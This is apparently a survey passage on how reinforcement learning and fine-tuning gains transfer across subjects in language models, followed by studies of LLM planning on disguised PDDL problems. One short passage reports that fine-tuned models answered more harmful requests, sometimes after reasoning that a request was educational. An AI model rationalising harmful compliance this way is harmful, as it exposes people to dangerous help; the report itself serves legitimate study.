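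The gains probably differ so much in size because the studies used different base models. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had already been trained on another model's written reasoning. The Qwen3 base models in the other two studies had no such training, so reinforcement learning on almost any subject could teach them basic habits, such as working through a problem in full and putting the answer in the required place. In a transfer matrix, gains from these habits count as transfer, though the habits are far from a general ability to reason.

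Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that a very small change to a model can produce most of the benefit of this training. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. For each of the four trained models, they then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five possible values. The copies kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they imitated, although the changes made to the copies took up about 15,000 times less space on average. A change this small can hold little new knowledge, so it must work mainly by altering how the model uses what it already knows.

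This fits both explanations researchers have offered for why mathematics is unusual. *When Domains Interact* proposes that extensive pretraining in mathematics makes it easy to improve by training on any other subject. Yang and colleagues suggest that the same pretraining makes training on mathematics less useful for other subjects, because it only sharpens an already strong skill. Both explanations can be true, but neither group tested them directly by comparing models with more and less mathematics in their pretraining.

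The ranking of training subjects also depends on which subjects are tested. In *When Domains Interact*, models trained on puzzles gained an average of 16.5 points across the three subjects they had not trained on, compared with 13.7 for logic, 8.9 for science and 7.3 for mathematics. The comparison is unfair to mathematics because the other three averages include gains in mathematics, the easiest subject to improve. On logic and puzzles alone, training on mathematics helped more than training on science. On science, it helped less than training on logic or puzzles did.

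The amount of training is a less promising explanation. Hu and colleagues found that their model got worse outside mathematics as training continued, so Yang and colleagues' brief training should have made mathematics look better, not worse. The model in *When Domains Interact* was trained the most, yet it improved in every subject.

How far a score can still rise also explains only part of the results. A model that already solves 84% of competition problems can't improve much on that test, but the puzzle scores in *When Domains Interact* started at about 2% and still rose by less than four points after training on other subjects. Hu and colleagues' model had the highest starting mathematics score of the three, and mathematics was still the best subject they tried for improving reasoning in others.

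The findings conflict most directly on programming. Hu and colleagues found that training on mathematics helped with programming, while Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of the two subjects point in slightly opposite directions. Running the same transfer matrix on both base models, with several training runs for each subject, would show whether the models account for the difference. For now, a developer can't assume that mathematics is a particularly good or bad source of transfer.

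### Training on several subjects

A developer can train a model on several subjects instead of choosing one. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on a random mixture of their six subjects did better on every target subject than any model trained on a single subject, even the one trained on the target subject itself. However, the mixture appears to have contained 6,000 problems, while each single subject had 1,000. If the mixture included the same 1,000 problems from the target subject, the other 5,000 must have helped, but perhaps only by giving the model more practice. A fair comparison would train the single-subject models for just as long.

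*When Domains Interact* compared training on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic with training on each subject alone. Mixed training gave higher scores in logic (95.4% compared with 88.1%) and science (40.0% compared with 38.3%), but a slightly lower score in mathematics (80.4% compared with 82.8%).

Training on the subjects one after another can give much worse results than mixing them. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but its score fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics. Training on mathematics first and then science gave 40.8%, slightly better than training on science alone. Mixing probably protects against this kind of forgetting because the model keeps training on every subject.

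Hu and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of about 13,300 problems from each of their three subjects. It scored 1.91 points higher than the base model in programming but 3.62 points lower in mathematics. The mixture may not have caused the lower mathematics score, since scores may vary widely between training runs or rounds of testing. After one pass through the mathematics problems, their main mathematics model scored 87.1% on MATH-500, but a second model scored only 72.6% at the same point in a longer run.

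All of these mixture experiments tested models on subjects that were included in the training, so they can't show whether broad training improves performance on a subject the developer left out, as Amodei expects. To test that, researchers would have to keep one of six subjects out of the training and check whether the model's score on it rises as they add the other five.

Theory can't yet replace such tests. Zhu and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for their compressed models on new problems, which were 9–51% above the accuracy of the base model. The proof relies on the fact that a very small change to a model can't store many answers, so a model that does well on its training problems should also do well on similar ones. But the guarantee covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the training data. To get a guarantee for a different subject, a developer has to test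 the model on problems from that subject with known answers.

The models trained in these experiments had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the longest runs lasted little more than a thousand steps. Hu and colleagues' comparison of existing models included a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Its average scores barely changed in mathematics or elsewhere, but its scores on some programming tests fell sharply, including from 65.2% to 10.4% on HumanEval. The leading companies train far larger models on many more kinds of task. Reasoning might transfer more in their models, because a better method would have more knowledge to draw on, or less, because the models have already learned the basic habits that account for some of the gains in small ones.

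## What decides how far a gain spreads?

Most of the experiments that trained models on one subject at a time varied the subject and always used RLVR. But two models trained on the same mathematics problems can differ widely in how well they do at programming, science or conversation. The subjects are the same for both models, so similarity between the subjects' reasoning steps can't explain the difference. Researchers have therefore looked at the training method, the reward, the teacher and what the base model could already do.

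### Imitating solutions or finding them

Huan and colleagues compared SFT with RLVR by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. The solutions for SFT came from Qwen3-32B. The table shows scores in per cent.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
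| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Average, other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
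| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| Average, little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 as RLVR's average for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score. RLVR also improved every other score, while SFT made the model worse at programming and much worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

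Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7%. Cheng and colleagues later measured the same base model at 54.3% on that test, so the lower score may be partly due to answers the scoring program couldn't read. Without ACPBench, the average gain in other reasoning is 9.5 points for RLVR and 0.9 for SFT.

Some of the losses also look like problems with the form of the answer. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, so guessing should score about 50%. The SFT copy scored 2.3%, so it probably seldom gave a usable yes or no.

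Huan and colleagues then measured how much each method had changed the model internally. Each layer of a model represents a text as a long list of numbers. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce these lists to two dimensions and calculated how far the average position had moved during training. On mathematics, the average position moved 8.5 units under RLVR and 19.2 under SFT.

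However, the distance a model's average position moves is a poor guide to how much the model forgets. On tasks that need little reasoning, the first two copies moved almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2 units), but performance rose under RLVR and collapsed under SFT. A third copy imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B had written with its long "thinking" mode switched off. It moved much farther on these tasks (113.7 units), yet it scored 29.0%, better than the first SFT copy's 21.1%.

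Another measure compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. If these are pᵢ and qᵢ for token i, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when the models agree. On IFEval's instructions, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the RLVR copy and 0.283 for the SFT copy without thinking mode. In one example, the instruction was to write an email resigning from a job. Compared with the base model's ranking of likely tokens, 14 tokens had changed rank in the RLVR copy's response and 158 in an SFT copy's. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which suggests that the SFT copy had learned to deliberate at length and did so even over a simple email.

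RLVR is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it has just written. Ordinary SFT is off-policy, because the text comes from another model or a person. In a later version of the study, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huan and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is what makes gains transfer, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning. A plausible reason is that on-policy training mostly adjusts the probability of text the model already produces, and so disturbs less of what it has already learned.

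### The same problems, a different base model

Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. These are some of the models' scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
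| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other programs) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CoQA | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, although some of these changes were smaller than one point. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions before this training, and it improved much less at mathematics. The comparison therefore shows that the starting model matters, but not which of its properties is responsible.

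Even Cheng and colleagues' Qwen results differ from those of Huan and colleagues, although both groups started from the same base model and drew on the same collection of problems. Huan's model improved slightly on IFEval and by five points on HaluEval, while Cheng's lost almost seven points on each. Cheng's model also reached only 33.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7% for Huan's, so the training runs or the test settings must have differed in some important way.

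In one of the ToolUse failures, a model trained on mathematics could still write a correct request but no longer stopped after it. The task was to write a request to a program for five facts about axolotls, which the base model did correctly. The trained model wrote the same request, but then asked for the result, made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so the test marked it wrong.

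Cheng and colleagues also used SFT to train both models on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma got worse on all 14. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen lost less because its teacher was from the same model family. In mathematics, SFT was a much better method for Qwen, raising its AIME 2024 score to 63.0%.

### When imitation spreads too

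Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier studies often stopped SFT too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they trained for eight passes on the same solutions, scores in programming, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following (IFEval) from 64.2% to 68.9%.

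Early in training, the model often pursued unproductive ideas and its answers became very long. They became shorter again as its scores recovered. Repetition mattered more than variety. With the number and size of training steps held equal, training eight times on 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while training once on 20,000 gave 46.8%.

Cheng and colleagues stopped SFT after one and a half passes, so their models may have been near the bottom of this dip. Ren and colleagues also trained a larger Gemma model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and it improved substantially outside mathematics late in training. This makes it less likely that Gemma models are unable to learn from a Qwen teacher.

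Longer training does not always help. Small models gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and tended to copy the length of the training solutions without their benefits. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on lower-quality solutions, its programming score fell to 20.4%. Their successful models also answered more harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. Reinforcement learning doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model also refused fewer harmful requests after mathematics training.

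Comparisons between the two methods can also be unfair because RLVR typically trains on many attempts at each problem, while SFT trains on one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, but it came close when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced. When they also added the same number of incorrect attempts, about 98,000, SFT matched reinforcement learning. They suggest that incorrect attempts still contain useful steps.

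The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, solutions from a copy of the same model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning worked better outside mathematics than those from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture with 70% from the copy worked better still. With the larger data set, 90% was best, and SFT then outperformed reinforcement learning. But this recipe still requires reinforcement learning to train the copy that produces most of the solutions.

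These averages, too, depend partly on whether a model answers in the required format. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question, guessing would score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement learning model 45.7%, and the model that imitated Qwen3-14B 1.1%.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that poor transfer from SFT may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. The evidence no longer supports a general rule that reinforcement learning transfers and SFT doesn't, though short SFT on another model's solutions is still a risky way to get broad gains.

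### Rewards without a correct answer

Developers often train models for conversation and other open-ended work, where a program can't check the answer, with a reward model, a separate model that has learned from human preferences to score whole responses. Comparisons with RLVR usually change both the reward and the training tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same settings, each on 5,000 prompts. The last two columns show how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's responses to a reference model's.

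| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions in many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions in many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
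| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The model trained on chat gained 7.6 points on MATH-500, although it was never rewarded for matching a correct answer. That is almost as much as the 8.2 points gained from training on mathematics with an answer check. Mathematics training produced 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard.

Mathematics training more than doubled the model's score on Arena-Hard, which gives some support to Amodei's claim that gains spread from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. But training on chat directly produced much larger gains, and more checkable data may not close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better at conversation than the model trained on mathematics. The base model was also very poor at conversation, so almost any training that taught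 it to give complete answers might have helped.

Yin and colleagues examined whether training on chat prompts had improved only the presentation of the model's mathematical answers. On MATH-500, the share of problems with a reasoning error fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while only 1.8% of the base model's answers failed because of their format. They suggest that the reward model may give correct reasoning higher scores. But the gain needed very little data. With 1,000 chat prompts, the model already scored 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, whereas its AlpacaEval score kept rising with more prompts. This fits the explanation in *When Domains Interact* that almost any reinforcement learning brings out mathematics a model learned in pretraining.

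A correct-answer check still helped most on the hardest problems. Training on mathematics with an answer check led to an average score of 14.3% over three years of the AIME competition, compared with 11.7% for training on chat.

### Learning mathematics from problems about code

On-policy distillation combines features of SFT and reinforcement learning. The student model writes its own solution, and a teacher model scores every token in it. The score is

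ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 20%. If the teacher would have given it 40%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 10%, the score is about −0.69, and training makes the token less likely. Computing these scores doesn't require knowing whether the final answer is correct.

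*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used this method with teachers that were good at mathematics. Problems the teacher could never solve were as useful for training as those it always solved, so the student was evidently learning a way of working rather than particular answers. Students that practised only on programming or science problems improved at mathematics almost to the teacher's level. Practice on instruction-following prompts also improved students' mathematics.

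Learning from a teacher model worked well mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. One student with 7 billion parameters learned less from Light-R1-14B, which came from a different base model, than from Polaris-7B, a weaker teacher that shared the student's base model. Li and colleagues compared the 16 tokens to which teacher and student each assigned the highest probability at each point. The overlap between these lists grew during training for pairs with the same base model, but stayed flat or declined for the others.

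Here, the student improved at mathematics after practice on programming problems because it was imitating a teacher that already had the mathematical skill. A transfer matrix would record this improvement as transfer from code to mathematics. Imitation can also make a student worse. One mathematics teacher was weaker at science than its student, and the student's science score fell whether the two worked on mathematics problems or science problems.

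Li and colleagues trained a student model with two teachers, assigning mathematics problems to Light-R1-14B and science and instruction-following prompts to Polaris-7B, which is also very good at mathematics. As they increased the share of mathematics problems, the student got worse at mathematics, because less of its training came from Polaris-7B, the teacher it learned from more easily.

One possible explanation is that teacher and student differ by only a very small change, since Zhu and colleagues found that such a change can account for most of the benefit of RLVR. Almost any text that exposes the difference could then help the student acquire all of it. If this is right, the results provide little evidence about whether mathematics and programming depend on the same ability.

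### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues separate the choice of a reasoning strategy from its execution to explain why the same training helps with some tasks and harms others. They gave 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming to Qwen3-14B-Base and to the copy trained on mathematics, and collected 16 responses per question from each model. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same strategy. Two strategies counted as different only if they represented the problem differently or relied on a different main idea.

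The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. For example, one question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart in a list. The base model used a fast search through a sorted list eight times, compared every pair six times, and used a third method twice. The trained model used the fast search all 16 times.

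But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these strategies might have appeared in a larger sample. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 responses.

In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, the probability of choosing strategy z and then writing answer y to problem x is

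π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z).

Training changes both factors, and the theorem concerns the first. For a new problem x′, let c(x′, xᵢ) measure how much the model's representation of x′ overlaps with its representation of training problem xᵢ. The support for a strategy is the sum of these overlaps over all the training problems on which that strategy is valid. Let S be the set of strategies with the most support. The theorem states that reinforcement learning eventually eliminates every strategy outside S and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the rest. For a strategy in S,

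π_RL(z | x′) = π₀(z | x′) / π₀(S | x′),

where π₀ is the base model's probability.

Suppose that on a new problem the base model chooses search with probability 0.2, algebra with 0.3 and recall of a known answer with 0.5. If the training problems support search and algebra equally, and recall less, S contains only search and algebra. Dividing by their combined probability of 0.5 raises search to 0.4 and algebra to 0.6, while recall falls to zero. The model is then twice as likely to choose a valid strategy on a problem that requires search, but it can no longer solve one that requires recall. If either search or recall would work, the chance of a valid choice falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

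Before training reaches this limit, the changes are smaller. Suppose there is one training problem, with an overlap of 0.5, and training has so far multiplied the probabilities of search and algebra on the training problem by 1.8 and the probability of recall by 0.2. The theorem raises each multiplier to the power of the overlap, so the probabilities on the new problem are proportional to 0.2 × 1.8^0.5, 0.3 × 1.8^0.5 and 0.5 × 0.2^0.5. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the middle column.

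| Strategy | Base model | Partway through training | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Algebra | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The proof assumes that training doesn't change how the model represents problems, that the representations of the training problems don't overlap, and that the model can learn to answer all of those problems correctly. It also assumes a very small penalty for moving away from the base model. To predict scores as well as choices, Cheng and colleagues also assume that training doesn't change execution on the new problem. If the model carries out a search correctly half the time, its success rate on the problem that needs search rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Real training also changes representations, so the theorem describes a simplified version of it.

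One result from Cheng and colleagues looks very much like the loss of a strategy. In one programming problem, the model must write a program that sums the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. A correct program that the researchers examined sorts the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs took too long.

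The theorem is less useful for prediction because nobody has measured the overlaps or listed the valid strategies for real tasks. Without that information, the theorem is compatible with either a gain or a loss on any of those tasks. It also doesn't obviously apply to failures such as the repeated request for axolotl facts, where the problem was a habit rather than a strategy.

By a similar theorem for SFT, the model keeps only the best-supported strategies among those the teacher demonstrated. If every demonstration in the example used algebra, search would disappear too, even though it would have worked on the training problems. This may explain why Hou and colleagues needed so many solutions. They identified 138 methods in their training data, many of them rare, and larger data sets covered more of the rare ones. As the data grew, the model also used these methods more often on tasks outside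 mathematics and solved more questions with them.

### Habits that work in several subjects

Some of what a model learns is more general than a strategy for one type of problem. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied four habits: verification (checking one's work), backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Mathematicians, programmers and dispatchers all use the first three. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) defines backward chaining as starting from the desired result and working out what must be true for it to hold.

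On the delivery problem, backward chaining would start from the goal of having the package in London and infer that somebody must unload it there. That requires the truck to be in London with the package inside.

Gandhi and colleagues found that models that already showed these habits improved more through reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits were the cause, they gave models without them a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the habits, and these models then improved significantly too. Most of this evidence comes from Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Backtracking and verification mattered most in that game, and Gandhi and colleagues leave open which habits would matter in programming or creative writing.

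Ren and colleagues tested whether habits from Countdown help elsewhere. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT on different kinds of solution.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, final summaries only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
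| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |

A model improved more at programming and science when trained on full reasoning about a simple arithmetic game than when trained on summaries of solutions to varied mathematics problems. The game contains no science and very little mathematics, so the model probably learned to try possibilities, check them and go back when they failed. This is some of the best evidence that a general habit of reasoning can transfer. Knowledge and variety still mattered, since training on full reasoning about the mathematics problems gave better results than the game on every test.

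The benefit also depended on the model. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the Countdown solutions added less than four points in programming and about two in science. A small model may imitate the phrase "let me check" without being able to find its mistakes.

### New reasoning or better selection?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models new ways to reason or makes them more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of. Yue and colleagues hold the second view. In their experiments, trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had one attempt at each problem, but fewer when both had many. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, and that training a model to imitate a stronger teacher can take it past that limit.

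Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Qwen's Pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5% but lowered its Pass@1024 from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025, Pass@1024 rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Each change in Pass@1024 comes from two questions out of 30 that only one version of the model, trained or untrained, solved. On three of these four questions, that version succeeded at most three times in 1,024 attempts, so the changes could easily be luck.

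Multiple-choice tests are no better for this purpose. The base model reached 100% on GPQA-Diamond with 1,024 attempts per question, but almost any model that guessed freely among the four options would do the same.

The evidence of expansion is better on BoxNet, which tests planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Before mathematics training, Qwen solved 34 of 100 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts; afterwards it solved 51. Gemma's total rose from 16 to 30, although its Pass@1 fell. On one problem, the original Gemma failed all 1,024 times and the trained one succeeded 749 times. If the original had succeeded even 0.3% of the time, it would probably have solved the problem at least once.

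Even this doesn't prove that the model learned any new step. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model chooses the right one with probability 0.5 each time. It will complete the solution about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. Solutions would appear where there had been almost none, even though the model could already produce every step.

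A language model also gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so the base model could in principle have written nearly any solution. It is more useful to ask whether it would do so within a practical number of attempts.

That number matters during training too. In the version of reinforcement learning that Huan, Cheng, Hou and their colleagues used, an attempt's reward counts only relative to the average reward across attempts at the same problem. If two of 16 attempts succeed, training makes those two more likely and the other 14 less likely. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing about which was better. The model will therefore almost never learn anything directly from a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

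Training on easier problems first might raise a model's chance of success on harder ones enough for learning to start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in stages like this, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond what its base model could do. It is then hard to tell whether training created a new ability or selected an existing one, because each stage selects among solutions that the previous stage made likely enough to find.

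The selection view implies that mathematics training can improve work in another subject only if the base model already has a suitable approach to that subject but uses it too rarely. The training might lead a model with good medical knowledge to check a diagnosis more carefully, but it wouldn't supply missing facts about a disease. A developer would need medical texts or a teacher model that can provide those facts.

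## Can language models plan, and does the ability carry to unfamiliar problems?

Planning problems suit this question unusually well because a program can generate any number of new ones and check every answer, and researchers can make a problem look unfamiliar without changing its solution. Between 2023 and 2026, the best language models went from failing almost all of these disguised problems to solving most of them. But a small model trained specifically to plan failed every problem of a kind that was new to it.

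### Rules without names

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the kinds of object, the relations that can hold between them (called predicates) and the possible actions. A task file names the particular objects and gives the starting state and the goal. The driving action from the delivery problem could look like this:

```
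(:action drive
  :parameters (?truck ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?truck ?to) (not (at ?truck ?from))))
```

The precondition requires the truck to be in the first city and a road to connect the two cities. The effect moves the truck to the second city. A program called VAL uses both files to check whether a proposed plan is executable and valid.

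Obfuscation replaces every meaningful name with an arbitrary one:

```
(:action qzv
  :parameters (?a ?b ?c)
  :precondition (and (xol ?a ?b) (rej ?b ?c))
  :effect (and (xol ?a ?c) (not (xol ?a ?b))))
```

The original and obfuscated versions of a problem have the same legal moves and the same solutions. A classical planner, which is a program that searches through possible states, does equally well on both because it doesn't use the meanings of names. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of deliveries, so it may put loading before driving without using the rules. Obfuscating the names removes that help, so a model that still succeeds has either worked from the rules or recognised the problem by its structure.

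A disguised problem is not really a new one, because its structure stays the same. The model also still gets a complete list of rules, which people planning a project or a journey rarely have. A lower score on disguised problems doesn't necessarily mean the model can't plan, since random strings are harder to keep track of, as they would be for a person.

### The early failures

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested models on Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Most people can do this easily. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 210 of 600 problems. It solved only one when the names in the problems were replaced with ordinary words whose meanings were misleading, and none when they were replaced with random strings.

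GPT-4 did slightly better in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests from the same group, solving 26 and 12 of 600 disguised problems. *PlanBench* concludes that the model's success on the ordinary version probably came from matching patterns, because changing the names should not have stopped a model that was reasoning.

Fine-tuning on planning problems didn't remove this weakness. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) trained a model on ordinary planning problems, then gave it a version of Blocksworld disguised with new names. Its answers still tended to use actions from the original game. The model may have matched the problem to Blocksworld, but it couldn't express the solution in unfamiliar terms.

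### Competing with classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues tested much stronger models in the 2026 version of their study. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them before. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in *PlanBench*. Each model got one attempt per task with no help from other software, and VAL checked the plans.

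GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, slightly more than the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The table gives the results by domain, with 45 tasks in each.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
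| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
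| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task in Spanner but only 16 in Rovers. A general method can produce results this uneven because some domains suit it better than others, so the gap doesn't show that the model relies on a collection of separate skills. LAMA, an older classical planner, applies the same procedure to every domain, yet it solved 45 tasks in Miconic, 15 in Spanner and 10 in Floortile.

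GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer. Some of Gemini's small drop may be due to chance. Each task was attempted only once, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the disguised Transport tasks than on the ordinary ones, and the previous version, Gemini 3 Pro, did the same in Blocksworld.

Corrêa and colleagues also read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before answering. The model often identified a disguised domain from its structure, for example by inferring that a grid with objects to push must be Sokoban. This happened in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. With the disguise, the model solved seven fewer tasks in total across the four domains it recognised and seven fewer across the four it didn't. This suggests that recognition was not the main reason for its success, since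 the drop would then have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

That is good evidence that Gemini wasn't just recalling which domain it was in. However, a model can have practised a type of problem during training without naming it later. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a well-known method: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes very little search, even with hundreds of blocks, so models can write extremely long plans for problems that aren't correspondingly hard. GPT-5's longest valid plan, for running a lift, had 1,729 steps.

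### Ten domains learned, two failed

A model can do well on domains like these without learning to plan in others. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B by supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 problems from ten domains, with solutions from a classical planner. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid. On 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase, it produced no valid plans.

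The failed plans usually had the right form and seldom broke a rule, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. On the delivery problem, a plan might go back and forth between Paris and London without loading the package. The trained model could evidently follow unfamiliar rules to some extent, though it may have been able to do that before the training. Belcamino and colleagues don't report the base model's scores on the two new domains, but they mention that the base model succeeded too rarely to learn from reinforcement learning directly, so transfer was probably zero rather than negative.

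They ran three further tests to diagnose the failure. In the first, they gradually increased the share of training problems in which every object, predicate and action had an arbitrary name that changed from problem to problem. The model should have done worse if it relied on the meanings of words or on seeing the same names every time. In the second, they removed the step numbers and brackets from the plans, without changing the actions, to see how much the model depended on formatting.

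The third test used SFT for one pass through the compact plans, then switched to RLVR, in which VAL automatically checked each plan. A valid plan received a reward of 1, a plan that obeyed the rules but missed the goal received 0.1, and a plan that broke a rule received −0.1. The table shows the percentage of valid plans in the ten trained domains.
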